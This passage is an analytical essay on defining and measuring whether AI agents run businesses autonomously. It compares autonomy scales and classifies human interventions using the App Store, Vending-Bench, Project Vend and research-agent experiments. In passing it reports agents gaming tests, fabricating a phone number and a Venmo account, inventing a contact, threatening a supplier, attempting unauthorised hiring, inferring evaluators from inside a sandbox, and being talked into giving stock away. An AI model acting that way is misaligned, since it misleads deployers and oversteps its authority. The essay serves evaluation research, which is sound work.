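Lassiter and Bent compare the scales for AI agents, along with one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Adding the driving levels to the comparison shows that a level number means little without the scale it comes from.

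| Scale | What varies | Third level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | Human and AI work as equals | Fully autonomous AI |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | What the system can do alone | Most tasks, with human input on critical ones | Every task, without oversight or control |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | The agent leads and consults the user | The user can only watch or shut the agent down |
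| SAE International | Who drives, and in what conditions | The system drives, but a person must be ready to take over | The system drives wherever a human could |
| OECD | Whether a human can approve or stop an action | The system acts unless a human stops it | The system acts with no human involvement |

Some of the conflict is only about words. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for the AI, while Feng and colleagues use it for the human. The disagreement about the top level matters more. Suppose an agent makes every decision in a shop, and the deployer can only read its logs or switch it off. Feng and colleagues would give the agent their highest rating. On the OECD's scale it would come third out of four, because a human can stop it, and it would also fall short of A.5.

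Almost every deployer can switch off its agent, so a definition that ruled out off-switches would exclude nearly every real shop. Feng and colleagues' approach works better for establishing who ran the business, because a switch that nobody used had no effect on that. But the switch may be the most important fact about the shop when the aim is to know whether people could lose control of the agent.

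Lassiter and Bent write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but this also depends on which autonomy scale is used. An agent in Vending-Bench 2 trades for a simulated year with no user to consult, which fits the fifth level of Feng and colleagues' scale, although only in a simulation.

The scales also differ in whether they treat autonomy as an ability or a design choice. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade what a system can do alone, so their scale could give a high rating to a strong agent that must ask before every purchase. Feng and colleagues grade how developers have set the system up to work, so their scale would give the same agent a low rating.

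The test that Feng and colleagues propose, called an assisted evaluation, blurs the difference between autonomy and capability, although they wanted to measure the two separately. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. Otherwise a helper gives approvals, then advice, then more direct help until the agent succeeds, and the help it needed determines its level. One agent could fail the unaided round because its developers built it to wait for approval, and another because it was not capable enough to do the tasks, yet both could end up at the same level.

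None of the five scales records what an agent decided in a particular run. The closest measure in Lassiter and Bent's discussion of autonomy is the human intervention rate, which tracks how often a supervisor has to step in. They list it as a safety metric.

### Autonomy with humans for the exceptions

In business research, a firm can count as autonomous even if people sometimes step in. *AI is the Strategy* (Bohnsack and de Wet, 2025) defines an "autonomous business model" as one in which AI agents do most of the work of creating, delivering and earning money from what the firm sells, with "minimal ongoing human intervention". The agents must also adapt to what they learn without anyone reprogramming them. People set the goals and handle situations that the AI flags as new.

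Bohnsack and de Wet's real example is Swan AI, an Israeli start-up whose three founders aimed to reach $30 million in annual recurring revenue without hiring anyone else. Its agents find potential customers for client companies, write to them, follow up and book meetings. A human salesperson at the client then tries to close the deal. Swan's founders still develop the AI, check its quality and win new clients. The agents provide the service that Swan sells, but people run much of the company, and Bohnsack and de Wet acknowledge that its autonomy is narrow in scope.

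The paper also uses "exception-based" inconsistently. Its definition applies the term to human oversight of an autonomous business, but its table of stages applies it to intervention in the stage before autonomy, when a business has a human in the loop. In the table, intervention in the autonomous stage is "rare".

There is a reasonable case for allowing exceptions. A human manager who phones the owner about a lawsuit still runs the shop, and an AI manager should not have to meet a stricter standard. Exceptions may also make little difference to risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to start earning money is about as risky as one that needs none.

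Rare decisions can be the important ones. An agent might set 10,000 prices in a year and leave the owner only the decision whether to renew the lease. The agent made almost every decision, but the owner decided whether the shop would exist the following year. New situations also call for the most judgement, so an agent that hands them all to a person avoids the hardest part of the job.

Whether exceptions are compatible with autonomy depends largely on when the deployer defines them. If the deployer says beforehand that people will handle lawsuits and the lease, those matters are outside the agent's scope, and the agent can still be fully autonomous over the rest. If the deployer defines exceptions during the run, it can call any rescue an exception. *AI is the Strategy* has the AI flag new situations, which partly avoids this problem, but the human who answers still makes a decision the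 agent was supposed to make.

### Two businesses that run untouched

A coin-operated vending machine can sell drinks for weeks with nobody nearby. Roboticists commonly use "autonomy" to mean the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator, as Feng and colleagues note, and the machine is highly autonomous in that sense. It also counts as an agent under one of the seven definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collected. That definition, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook on AI, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, as the machine does when it detects a coin and drops a can.

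An online reseller that follows fixed rules is harder to classify. Suppose a program lists every product that a wholesaler offers for under $10, charges 40% more than it pays, reorders when five are left and refunds any return within 30 days. It can also trade for weeks without human intervention, and it appears to choose products and set prices. The rule-based program in MerchantBench was similar.

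Even the leading AI companies define agents differently, so whether such a program counts as one depends on the definition. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which the reseller seems to meet. Anthropic's definition requires a language model that directs its own process, which excludes the reseller.

Neither the vending machine nor the reseller contains an AI model, so neither is a business run by AI. But replacing the program with a language model that followed the same four rules would not change who ran the business. A definition must therefore also require that the agent make several kinds of business decision during the run, and that the deployer not have fixed the answers beforehand. Both requirements are necessary because a system can meet one without the other.

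| | Answers fixed beforehand | Answers left open |
|---|---|---|
| **At most one kind of decision** | Coin-operated vending machine | An airline's fare-setting software |
| **Several kinds of decision** | Fixed-rule reseller | An agent that chooses stock, prices and suppliers |

Ryanair, for example, uses software that adjusts its fares in real time according to demand and competitors' prices. Bohnsack and de Wet nevertheless describe the airline as augmented by AI, because its managers still decide where it flies and how it responds to rivals.

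The condition is needed mainly because the systems that decide least would otherwise count as the most autonomous. A vending machine, for example, never needs advice about a supplier because it never deals with one. If only weeks without human intervention counted, a deployer could improve an agent's record by taking decisions away from it.

The condition also shows who made each decision. When the reseller adds 40% to a price, it carries out a choice its programmer made before the run. Another definition in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's collection, by Shavit and colleagues (2023), excludes systems whose behaviour somebody specified in advance. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) similarly uses levels that rise as users provide less input and developers write less of the code. The reseller needs no input from its user, but its developer wrote all of its code.

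Fixed rules also fail when conditions change. Lassiter and Bent cite the argument that a purely reactive system, which has only set responses to set situations, can handle only what its designers anticipated. If the wholesaler added a $5 delivery charge that the program did not account for, the reseller would lose money on every sale, since its margin is always below $4. The losses would continue until somebody rewrote the rule or the money ran out.

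A long run may not make the condition unnecessary. It would plausibly expose the reseller in a changing market, but a vending machine in a quiet building might sell the same drinks for years, and a longer run would only strengthen the case for calling it autonomous.

Another objection is that "fixed beforehand" is vague, since every agent has instructions and some of them are rules. One test is whether someone who had read the instructions could have worked out the decision before the agent made it. They could have worked out the reseller's prices, but not the choices of an agent told only to stock what customers will like. Many cases will fall in between, such as an agent that may choose any price within 5% of a competitor's, so any claim of autonomy should be published with the agent's instructions.

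The condition might also reward needless activity. A good manager sometimes changes nothing, and an agent that changes its prices every hour should not seem more autonomous for doing so. Counting the kinds of decisions an agent makes, rather than the number of changes, avoids most of this problem. Keeping a price also counts as a decision if the logs show that the agent reviewed it.

One objection does succeed in limiting the condition to definitions of a business run by an AI. An economist measuring how much labour automation saves doesn't need the condition, because a fixed-rule reseller saves as many hours as an AI agent that does the same work.

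### Autonomy over a listed set of decisions

An agent may control a shop's prices but have no say over its suppliers, so calling it autonomous is incomplete without saying which decisions it controls. SAE International assigns a level of driving automation to the feature in use, so a car with several automated features can be at different levels at different times. A shop agent's autonomy can likewise be described separately for each kind of decision. Six kinds cover most of running a shop.

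| Decision | What it includes | Coin machine | Fixed-rule reseller | Vending-Bench agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | What to sell and how much to order | Owner | Programmer's rule | Agent |
| Price | What to charge, and when to discount | Owner | Programmer's rule | Agent |
| Suppliers | Whom to buy from, and on what terms | Owner | Owner | Agent |
| Staff | Whom to hire and dismiss, and who works when | Owner | Owner | No staff to hire |
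| Strategy | What kind of business to run, and where | Owner | Owner | Tester |
| Closure | Whether to stop trading | Owner | Owner | Tester |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that its business had closed, but it still owed the daily fee because, as the last row shows, closing the business was not a decision the agent could make.

Bohnsack and de Wet use an analogy from the strategy scholars Casadesus-Masanell and Ricart that helps separate the rows. Strategy is like designing and building a car, the business model is the car, and tactics are how one drives it. Setting prices and reordering stock are tactics. A Vending-Bench agent makes these tactical decisions, but somebody else decided that it would have a vending machine and where the machine would be.

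One way to turn the six rows into a verdict is to use the lowest rating. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) does this for scientific agents, which it rates in several areas, so an agent at Level 3 in experiments but Level 2 in reasoning counts as Level 2 overall. Applied to all six decisions, this method would give an agent that chose its own stock, prices and suppliers the same rating as a coin machine if the deployer kept the power to close the shop. The method works better if the claim first names the decisions it covers and the agent then has to make all of them. For example, the claim might be that the agent made every decision about stock, prices and suppliers in one shop from March to August.

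An agent should count as running a shop only if it decides at least the stock, prices and suppliers, as well as the staff if there are any. The owner can keep decisions about strategy and closure, because people readily say that a hired manager runs a shop even if somebody else could sell it. But closure matters most to anyone worried about AI systems that people cannot control. An agent that chooses all the stock is still under human control if its deployer can close the business, and much less so if the deployer cannot.

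The deployer should publish the list of the agent's responsibilities before the run starts. Otherwise, a deployer that has to take over supplier negotiations in the third month can say afterwards that they were never the agent's job.

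## Which human acts count as interventions

Even when a deployer has published a list of the agent's decisions, people can disagree about whether anyone interfered with them. An owner who changes a price has clearly intervened, but the case is less clear if she only restarts a crashed computer so the agent can keep setting prices. She has made none of the agent's decisions, but the shop would have stopped without her. Most disputes are about this kind of rescue and about humans approving what the agent decides.

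Leaving such acts out of a report can change what the result seems to show. In one experiment that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, researchers had two coding agents try to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed when working alone, producing solutions that gamed the test, but one of them, Claude Code, succeeded with a person guiding it. Anyone who heard only about the success would think Claude Code had done the task alone.

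### An agent publishes an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues' own experiment is a useful test case because they logged each time a person stepped in. They asked an agent to build a simple app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the paperwork than the programming. A developer has to get signing certificates, prepare screenshots and a description, put a privacy policy on a public web page, fill out compliance questionnaires and answer any objections from Apple's reviewers. The agent was responsible for everything except the steps Apple's rules reserve for people, such as opening the developer account and releasing the finished app.

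The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 using OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that can operate a browser and keep an agent working for days. The team gave the agent a virtual Mac with broad permissions, along with email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. Setup took about eight person-hours and $50 in model fees. Two dry runs, which stopped short of submitting anything to Apple, exposed bugs that the team fixed before the main run.

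The experiment would succeed if the app was published. As a second measure, Kapoor and colleagues counted interventions, separating unavoidable ones from those that reflected the agent's own limitations. They checked on the agent once a day, and it could ask for help. They told it that they were evaluating it and that unnecessary requests would count against it, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs.

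The agent needed about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple took 10 days to approve it. The whole run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. Nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied, because the team had set the agent to wake every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. Partway through the wait, without being told to, the agent handed these checks to subagents and shortened its memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

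People stepped in five times.

| What a person did | Why | Charged to the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Dealt with a two-factor authentication prompt | Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs | No |
| Logged in to the Apple developer account | The agent had to ask a person to sign in | No |
| Approved the app's release | App Store policy | No |
| Restarted OpenClaw | Its background process crashed | No |
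| Helped with missing credentials | The agent had lost track of login details it already had | Yes |

In the last case, the agent asked for help, and a team member suggested reusing the credentials. The agent searched its memory but did not try to sign in. Instead, it found a key that gave software access to the account, still in the expected hidden folder, and used it to resume checking for Apple's reply. Kapoor and colleagues describe this as a lapse in memory management, since the agent could use the account once it had found a way in. They attribute the lapse to the agent because nothing outside it had made the help necessary.

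They acknowledge that calling the OpenClaw crash an infrastructure failure was a judgment call. OpenClaw was the scaffold, part of the system that anyone deploying the agent would use. The crash was bad luck if the claim is about Claude Opus 4.6, but if the claim is about Claude running in OpenClaw, the crash was the system's own failure and the count rises from one to two. The missing credentials raise the same problem, because keeping track of notes over ten days is partly the scaffold's job. For a business, the claim should be about the whole system, because a model alone cannot open a shop.

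Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators let people help with incidental obstacles but record exactly when, why and how they do so. They found that other published experiments rarely explain how help was classified. Their own accounts differ slightly. In the paper, they name three causes for the four acts they excuse, and they mention the login only in the accompanying essay. If evaluators logged each act separately, readers who disagreed with a classification could do their own count.

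### The invented phone number

Apple asked for a phone number on its review form. The agent made up a plausible one from the numbers reserved for fiction instead of asking the team for a real one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team learned the number was fake only when it read the logs later.

Kapoor and colleagues count two errors by the agent, only one of which led to an intervention. They had told the agent that it was being evaluated and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it. They suggest these instructions may have encouraged it to invent the number, though they gave them partly because they feared the agent might otherwise avoid asking for help even when it should.

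The cause is uncertain because there was only one run. Repeating the task with and without the warning would be a fairer test. Whatever the cause, an agent can improve its score by guessing if a criterion counts only requests for help, and in a shop the guess might be a tax number or an allergen label. An evaluator should therefore count uncaught errors as well as interventions, and should not penalize an agent for requesting a fact that only its deployer knows.

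### The strict and attributable standards

A strict standard allows the deployer no input after the start. It measures deployable independence, which is whether somebody could switch the agent on and walk away. An attributable standard counts as interventions only the help the agent needed because of its own shortcomings. This measures upper-bound ability, which is what the agent can do when nothing unrelated to its ability gets in the way.

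Under the strict standard, the agent in the app experiment failed, with five interventions. But no agent could have passed, because Apple requires a person to approve the release, so the failure partly reflects Apple's rules. Under the attributable standard there was one intervention, so even this standard would not support a claim that the agent needed no help. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the agent had not fully automated the process but had come close.

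Which count matters depends on who is using it. Apple has to worry about spammers, who would click through the prompts themselves, so the attributable count is the better warning. Because of this risk, Kapoor and colleagues gave Apple four weeks' notice before publishing. Someone who hoped to publish an app during a two-week holiday would care about the strict count, because the app would have been stuck at the first prompt that only a person could answer.

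The attributable standard has a forerunner in guidelines by METR (2024), an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR calls a failure "spurious" if it has nothing to do with underlying ability and a small, general fix would remove it, as with crashes and websites that block bots. "Real" failures, such as trouble using information from earlier in the task, have no obvious fix. Testers may patch a spurious failure during a test and let the agent continue, but they must leave real ones alone. These rules would excuse the OpenClaw restart but not the help with the credentials, which matches Kapoor and colleagues' count. METR calls its guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", so the agreement is not independent proof that the line is in the right place.

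One weakness of the attributable standard is that somebody has to decide which failures to excuse. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that testers will overestimate a model if they wrongly treat its failures as spurious. A deployer that classifies its own interventions has an incentive to make that mistake.

The attributable standard also misses human approvals given only out of caution. Suppose an owner approves every order her agent places, although the agent has never needed correcting. Her approvals make up for no shortcoming, so the attributable count is zero, even though the agent has never made a final decision. The standard measures what the agent is capable of rather than how much it decides on its own. The strict standard counts her approvals but treats them the same as restarting a server.

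| Human act | Strict standard | Attributable standard |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up beforehand | Does not count | Does not count |
| Act required by law or a platform | Counts | Does not count |
| Repairing infrastructure | Counts | Counts if the agent caused the fault |
| Clearing an incidental obstacle | Counts | Does not count |
| Answering the agent's request | Counts | Counts if a better agent would not have asked |
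| Approving or vetoing | Counts | Counts if the agent's poor judgement made it necessary |
| Correcting the agent's error | Counts | Counts |
| Changing the prompt, tools or model | Counts | Counts if it makes up for a shortcoming |
| Suggestion from a customer | Does not count | Does not usually count |

Judging whether the agent ran the business requires testing each human act separately for how it affected the decisions on the agent's list.

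### Setting up, and acts that the rules require

A deployer can do much of an agent's work during setup. The app agent did not have to open its own accounts, and the dry runs removed bugs that might have stopped it. A deployer can also write instructions that settle business decisions in advance. But a new human manager also receives keys, a budget and a job description. Kapoor and colleagues add that setup only has to be done once, and a spammer could reuse it for thousands of apps. Setup should not count as intervention if the deployer finished it before an announced start and left the listed decisions open.

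This exemption is easy to abuse. If a shop is close to bankruptcy in its second month, the deployer could rewrite the instructions, add money and announce a new start, making the rescue look like setup. The deployer should therefore report every run it abandoned. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and announce the acceptances without mentioning the rejections.

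The strongest reason to count a human act that a law or platform requires is practical, because somebody has to be available to do it, and a deployer with a thousand apps has to approve a thousand releases. The reason not to count it is that the rule would apply to even the best imaginable agent, so we learn nothing about this agent when a person complies with it. The act is a formality only if the person did just what the rule required. For example, the agent's App Store screenshot had visible formatting errors. If a team member had fixed them while approving the release, that would have been a correction, whatever Apple's policy said about the approval. Likewise, signing a shop's lease is a formality only if the signer did not also choose the premises.

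### Repairs and incidental obstacles

A repair to infrastructure should not count as an intervention if it only returns the system to its earlier state, adds no advice, and fixes a fault the agent did not cause. An electrician who restores power to a human-run shop is not managing the shop. A repair would count if the agent had filled its own disk with notes until the computer stopped, because the agent caused that fault. Even an exempt repair depends on somebody noticing the fault, and without that person the business would have stopped trading.

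Kirgis and colleagues wrote a software patch that is a borderline case of intervention. In their experiments, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 in model fees to answer research questions from two unpublished papers, and researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results. A bug in OpenClaw kept crashing the sessions. The patch restarted the session, gave the agent a short summary of the error and directed it back to its project files. It ran 14 times in one experiment and five times in the other.

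The summary gave the agent some information, so the repair did slightly more than restore the earlier state. But each restart also lost context, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference in quality between the two papers despite the unequal number of restarts. Reviewers rejected both papers. A log should separate human acts from automatic ones, because in this case a person intervened once, by writing the patch, and software then made 19 repairs.

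An incidental obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA, is easy to excuse because it keeps software out however well the software can run a shop. But if most wholesalers' websites use CAPTCHAs, getting past them is part of buying stock, and an agent that can't do so needs a person every week. METR counts some failures as spurious only if an attentive person with no expertise or special knowledge of the task could spot and correct them. The same test for a shop could be whether a passer-by could clear the obstacle. A passer-by could solve a CAPTCHA but wouldn't know whether to accept a supplier's new terms.

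### Answering, approving and correcting

An owner's answer to an agent's question counts as an intervention if it contains a decision on the agent's list, or a fact that the agent already had or could have found. Human managers also ask their owners questions, and some facts are known only to the owner. Counting every question as an intervention would penalise ordinary good sense and, as the phone number suggests, might encourage agents to make facts up. But if no questions counted, an agent could pass its whole job back by asking what to stock, what to charge and whom to buy from.

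By this test, the help with the credentials counts as an intervention, because the team had already given them to the agent. A request for a phone number would not have counted, assuming the team had never given the agent one. If the agent asks the owner which of two suppliers they prefer, that counts, even if the owner replies in one word.

Whether approvals count as interventions is harder to decide. The argument for counting them is that an agent that cannot act until somebody agrees has only made a proposal. The argument against is that many human managers also need permission to spend above a limit, and that an owner who agrees to everything has changed nothing. An approval should count whenever it concerns a listed decision and the agent could not have gone ahead without it. It counts even if the owner approves every order automatically, because the agent still had to wait for her.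 A veto counts whether or not approval was formally required, because it changes the result.

Few people would dispute that correcting an agent's error is an intervention. The best argument for an exemption is that owners correct human managers too, and that a deployer shouldn't leave customers overcharged to protect a clean record. That argument supports correcting the error, but the correction should still be logged. An act is a correction if it leads the agent to revisit a listed decision it had treated as finished, even if the person doesn't say what the new decision should be.

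Kirgis and colleagues made such a correction when their agents submitted nearly unreadable papers. The researchers asked for a more accessible version but rewrote nothing themselves. They still report that the agents did all the engineering without human help, because the request came after the engineering was finished. This is reasonable when the stages of a task are separate, but in a shop they rarely are. Correcting Monday's prices, for example, changes how much stock the agent needs on Tuesday.

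### Changing the agent during the run

A deployer can also alter the agent by rewriting its prompt, adding a tool or replacing the model. One such change can influence every later decision, so it may matter more than many individual corrections. But banning all such changes would make long runs impractical, because few companies leave their software unchanged for a year and the maker of a model may withdraw it before the run ends.

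Kirgis and colleagues allowed only scaffold changes that would apply to machine-learning research in general, and they made none specific to either research question. This rule stops evaluators from giving the agent an answer, but they could still use general advice to rescue it from a mistake. For example, "Never sell below cost" applies to every shop, but adding it to the prompt of an agent that has just lost money that way would correct that agent's mistake.

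A better test is what prompted the change. A change the deployer scheduled before the start, such as a model upgrade on the first of each quarter, is part of the setup. A change made in response to how the agent has been running the business is an intervention. Repairing a bug unrelated to the agent's decisions is infrastructure work.

Replacing the model also makes it unclear which model the business's record belongs to. If one model runs a shop for three months and another runs it for the next three, the record does not show that either could have run it for six. The deployer can still claim that the system as a whole ran for six months if it announced its upgrade policy in advance. Anthropic reported the later trial of its office shop, which used newer models and more locations, as a separate second phase.

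Changing the rules of the run can also help an agent. By the deadline, Kirgis and colleagues' agents had submitted drafts that their own automated reviewer rated a weak reject. The team gave them 24 more hours to see the best they could do. This made sense for measuring the upper limit of their ability, and the human reviewers rejected the papers anyway. If they had accepted one, the extra day would have become part of the dispute over what the agent had achieved. Similarly, a deployer who was also a shop's landlord could help the agent running the shop by accepting the rent late.

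Even a prompt to keep going can be an intervention. According to a leaderboard note quoted by Kirgis and colleagues, somebody "manually prompted" GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped early on PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train small language models. METR's guidelines classify giving up with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure, because a little extra training could fix it. That is fair when estimating what a slightly improved model could do. But a shop owner who had to tell her agent every afternoon to carry on would have good reason to say that it could not run the shop alone.

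Kirgis and colleagues later repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. They wrapped the agent in a loop that restarted it whenever it stopped with budget remaining, after another model had reviewed its draft. The loop served the same purpose as the human prompts to GPT-5.5, but it was part of the system from the start, so it was not a human intervention. The distinction matters because anyone who deploys the agent can deploy the loop with it, whereas a person has to be there each time.

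Evaluators have a lot of freedom in deciding what to excuse. In an essay about the research experiments, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team acknowledges that it is known for a particular position in the debate over AI progress, and says it would like "adversarial collaborators" in its core group for future work. A shop's deployer could similarly have a sceptic classify the interventions.

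### Suggestions from customers

Listening to customers is part of running a shop, so a manager who starts stocking oat milk because people ask for it is still running the shop. But customers can have far more influence than that. Wall Street Journal staff who were testing the agent that ran their office kiosk talked it into giving away its stock. That could be seen as the staff's decision rather than the agent's.

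The episode is better described as a bad decision by the agent than as human intervention. A human shopkeeper who falls for a confidence trick is still running the shop, and a real business has to survive customers who lie. The test for intervention is whether the person had any power that ordinary customers lack. The journalists could only use persuasion, so the agent was still acting autonomously, even though it showed poor judgment.

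An employee of the deployer who shops there may have more influence over the agent than an ordinary customer, who can only try to persuade it. She may know the agent's instructions or want the experiment to succeed, and the agent may treat her remarks as orders. If she tells the agent that it is selling drinks below cost, her advice is closer to a correction from the deployer than to a customer's complaint. A deployer can reduce this ambiguity by keeping its staff out of the shop or, if that is impossible, by logging what they say to the agent.

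### Watching without acting

Kapoor and colleagues checked every day that their agent had not silently stalled, and they could have stopped the run. On most days they did nothing more. In their survey, they call this kind of role "monitoring" and include the office shop, although Andon Labs staff did much more there than watch. In true passive monitoring, which is narrower, a person reads the logs and could stop the agent at any moment but never does.

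One view is that this person has intervened, because she chose to let each order through. Her presence may also have made the run possible, since a deployer will trust an agent with more money if somebody can stop it. If she would have ended the run at the first serious mistake, it is also weak evidence of what the agent would do with nobody there. And the agent may act differently if it knows about her, which is hard to keep it from finding out. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how an OpenClaw agent inside a sandbox identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

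The opposing view is that an intervention has to change something. If the watcher had slept through the run, the agent would have placed the same orders at the same prices. Counting her presence as an intervention would exclude nearly every real shop, as a ban on off-switches would, and it would discourage monitoring, which is a sensible precaution. After finding the invented phone number, Kapoor and colleagues recommended more monitoring, with a second agent reviewing the first one's actions as they happen.

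The second view is more convincing for the claim that no human intervened, because that claim is about what people did. The run was still supervised if someone was reading the logs, and the deployer should say so. The deployer should also write down beforehand what would lead the watcher to stop the run. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether she let it continue because the agent was doing well or because she had decided to let the agent fail.

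Silence counts as an intervention when the agent waits for objections before acting. Suppose an agent announces that it will order 400 candles in an hour unless somebody objects. Its owner reads the message and does nothing, and the order goes through. She has approved the order, just as she would have by clicking a button. If the agent had placed the order without waiting and she had read about it afterwards, she would not have intervened.

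## Workers, signatures and approvals in shops run by AI

A shop assistant who unpacks boxes all day may interfere with an agent's decisions as little as someone who only reads its logs. Andon Labs relies on this distinction between doing physical work and making decisions. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Fortune, June) that Lukas Petersson describes the company's shops as having zero human "decision-makers". Lichtenberg added that the agents still need people for physical tasks.

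Taken literally, Petersson's claim is false of any shop with staff, because shop assistants decide for themselves how to deal with rude customers and shoplifters. It makes more sense if it covers only the decisions on the agent's list. A shop with twenty shelf-stackers could then count as run without human intervention, but not one where an owner approves each purchase, even if the owner is the only human there.

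### Labour and control

Suppose an agent tells a worker to put out 60 jars of honey at $18 each. If the worker does so, she has supplied labour. If she thinks the price is absurd and marks the jars $12 without telling anyone, she has made a pricing decision, and people who judge the agent by the shop's sales will credit it with her judgement. If the owner later reads about the honey and replaces the model with a newer one, the price of honey stays the same, but the owner has changed what will set every later price.

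A worker supplies only labour, not control, if the shop would have sold the same goods at the same prices, bought from the same suppliers and kept the same staff had a different competent worker received the same instructions. This depends largely on how specific the instructions are. A worker asked for 24 cans of Coke Zero has no choice about what to stock, while one asked for something people will like decides what the shop stocks.

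When workers quietly correct an agent's mistakes, they do the most damage to the evidence, because the corrections leave no trace in the agent's logs. Conscientious workers do this without thinking. A deployer that wants to test an agent therefore has to ask its staff to carry out foolish orders that are legal and safe, or to object openly, even though this feels unnatural. A worker can tell the agent that the honey is too expensive, because this only gives the agent information and the agent still sets the price.

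A listed decision that the agent hands to a worker should count as the worker's. Otherwise, an agent could hire an experienced manager, tell her to run the shop and then do nothing for a year, and the shop would qualify as run by AI even though a person chose its stock and prices. This is stricter than how we judge human bosses, who get credit for choosing good managers.

### Project Vend, first phase

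In spring 2025, Claudius, an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7, relied on Andon Labs for labour. When the fridge needed filling, it sent a request and somebody came to the office. Claudius appears to have chosen the stock and prices itself, and the best evidence is how bad some of its choices were. Anthropic reported that Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up. The shop's net worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. A person secretly running the shop would be unlikely to have left all these mistakes uncorrected. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run vending in its offices.

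Claudius had less control over its suppliers. It could find real suppliers on the web but could buy only from Andon Labs. Claudius once invented a conversation with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs. When an employee pointed out that no such person existed, it threatened to look for another restocking service, though it had no working email to hire one with.

A deployer that is secretly the wholesaler can also block a foolish order without disclosing the veto, by saying the item is out of stock. Anthropic does not describe this happening, but under this arrangement an outsider would have been unable to detect such a veto.

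### Project Vend, second phase

The business had improved by December 2025, when Anthropic published *Project Vend*, its account of the second phase. Claudius then had two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared.

Nearly everything else had changed too. Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5, and rewrote its instructions based on the first phase. It gave Claudius customer-tracking software, a web browser, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It also instructed Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The customers, all colleagues, had also begun to tire of pressing it for discounts.

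Anthropic acknowledges that the two phases aren't cleanly separated, because the team kept changing the system throughout. Most of the changes were sensible engineering, but they were also interventions, since they responded to how Claudius had been running the shop. The better results are therefore due to both Claudius and the people who kept rebuilding it, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

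Anthropic also deliberately gave Claudius no payment interface, so that it would always check with a human before buying anything. Buying stock is the central decision in a shop, and Claudius could not complete it alone. The need for approval is enough to show that the second phase did not run without human intervention, whether or not restocking the fridges counts as intervention.

A deployer that replaces its human approver with a copy of the agent removes the human intervention and most of the scrutiny. Anthropic gave Claudius an AI boss called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and declared that all financial decisions needed its consent. Seymour's approvals were not human interventions, because it was part of the system, and they were a weak check. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about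 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money in spite of Seymour, and notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots.

People also had to rescue the agents from their own decisions:

- An engineer asked to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions, and both agents were ready to agree. Another employee told them that a 1958 law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled.
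- After a report of thefts, Claudius tried to hire the person who had reported them as a security officer at $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone, and that the pay was below California's minimum wage.
- During a vote on a name for the AI boss, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had become the actual chief executive. The project's overseers took control back and gave it to Seymour.

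The last rescue was plainly an intervention, because only the deployer could have done it. The onion warning is a less clear case. Any well-informed customer could have given it, and the agents cancelled the deal themselves. But the person who gave it worked for the deployer, and without that warning the shop would probably have signed an illegal contract.

Anthropic concluded that the agents "still needed a great deal of human support". People delivered goods, stacked shelves and got the agents out of trouble with customers, but only the help with customers bears on autonomy. Petersson remembers the period more favourably. He told Lichtenberg that six months after installation the machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that he now doubts humans could do much better. The two accounts could both be right about profits, but they are hard to reconcile on who was running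 the shop.

### The other office machines and the newsroom

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) says the agents made all business decisions, but also that none had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention from the Andon Labs team".

An agent once held a "Happy Hour" during which it priced everything at $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. By its own count, it promised goods worth about $493,000 in return for $40. It then asked Andon Labs whether it should revise the orders to avoid insolvency. The exchange led it to cancel them, and may have been the only reason the business survived the day. The guidance was an intervention because the agent had asked for a decision about prices and orders.

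Human review also stopped an email in which an agent tried to license algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on behalf of a customer who claimed to have $1 million. When customers led agents astray, Andon Labs' staff and sometimes well-meaning customers reminded the agents of their profit goal. The company found that these reminders helped keep the agents on track, which suggests that an agent left alone with its customers would have done worse.

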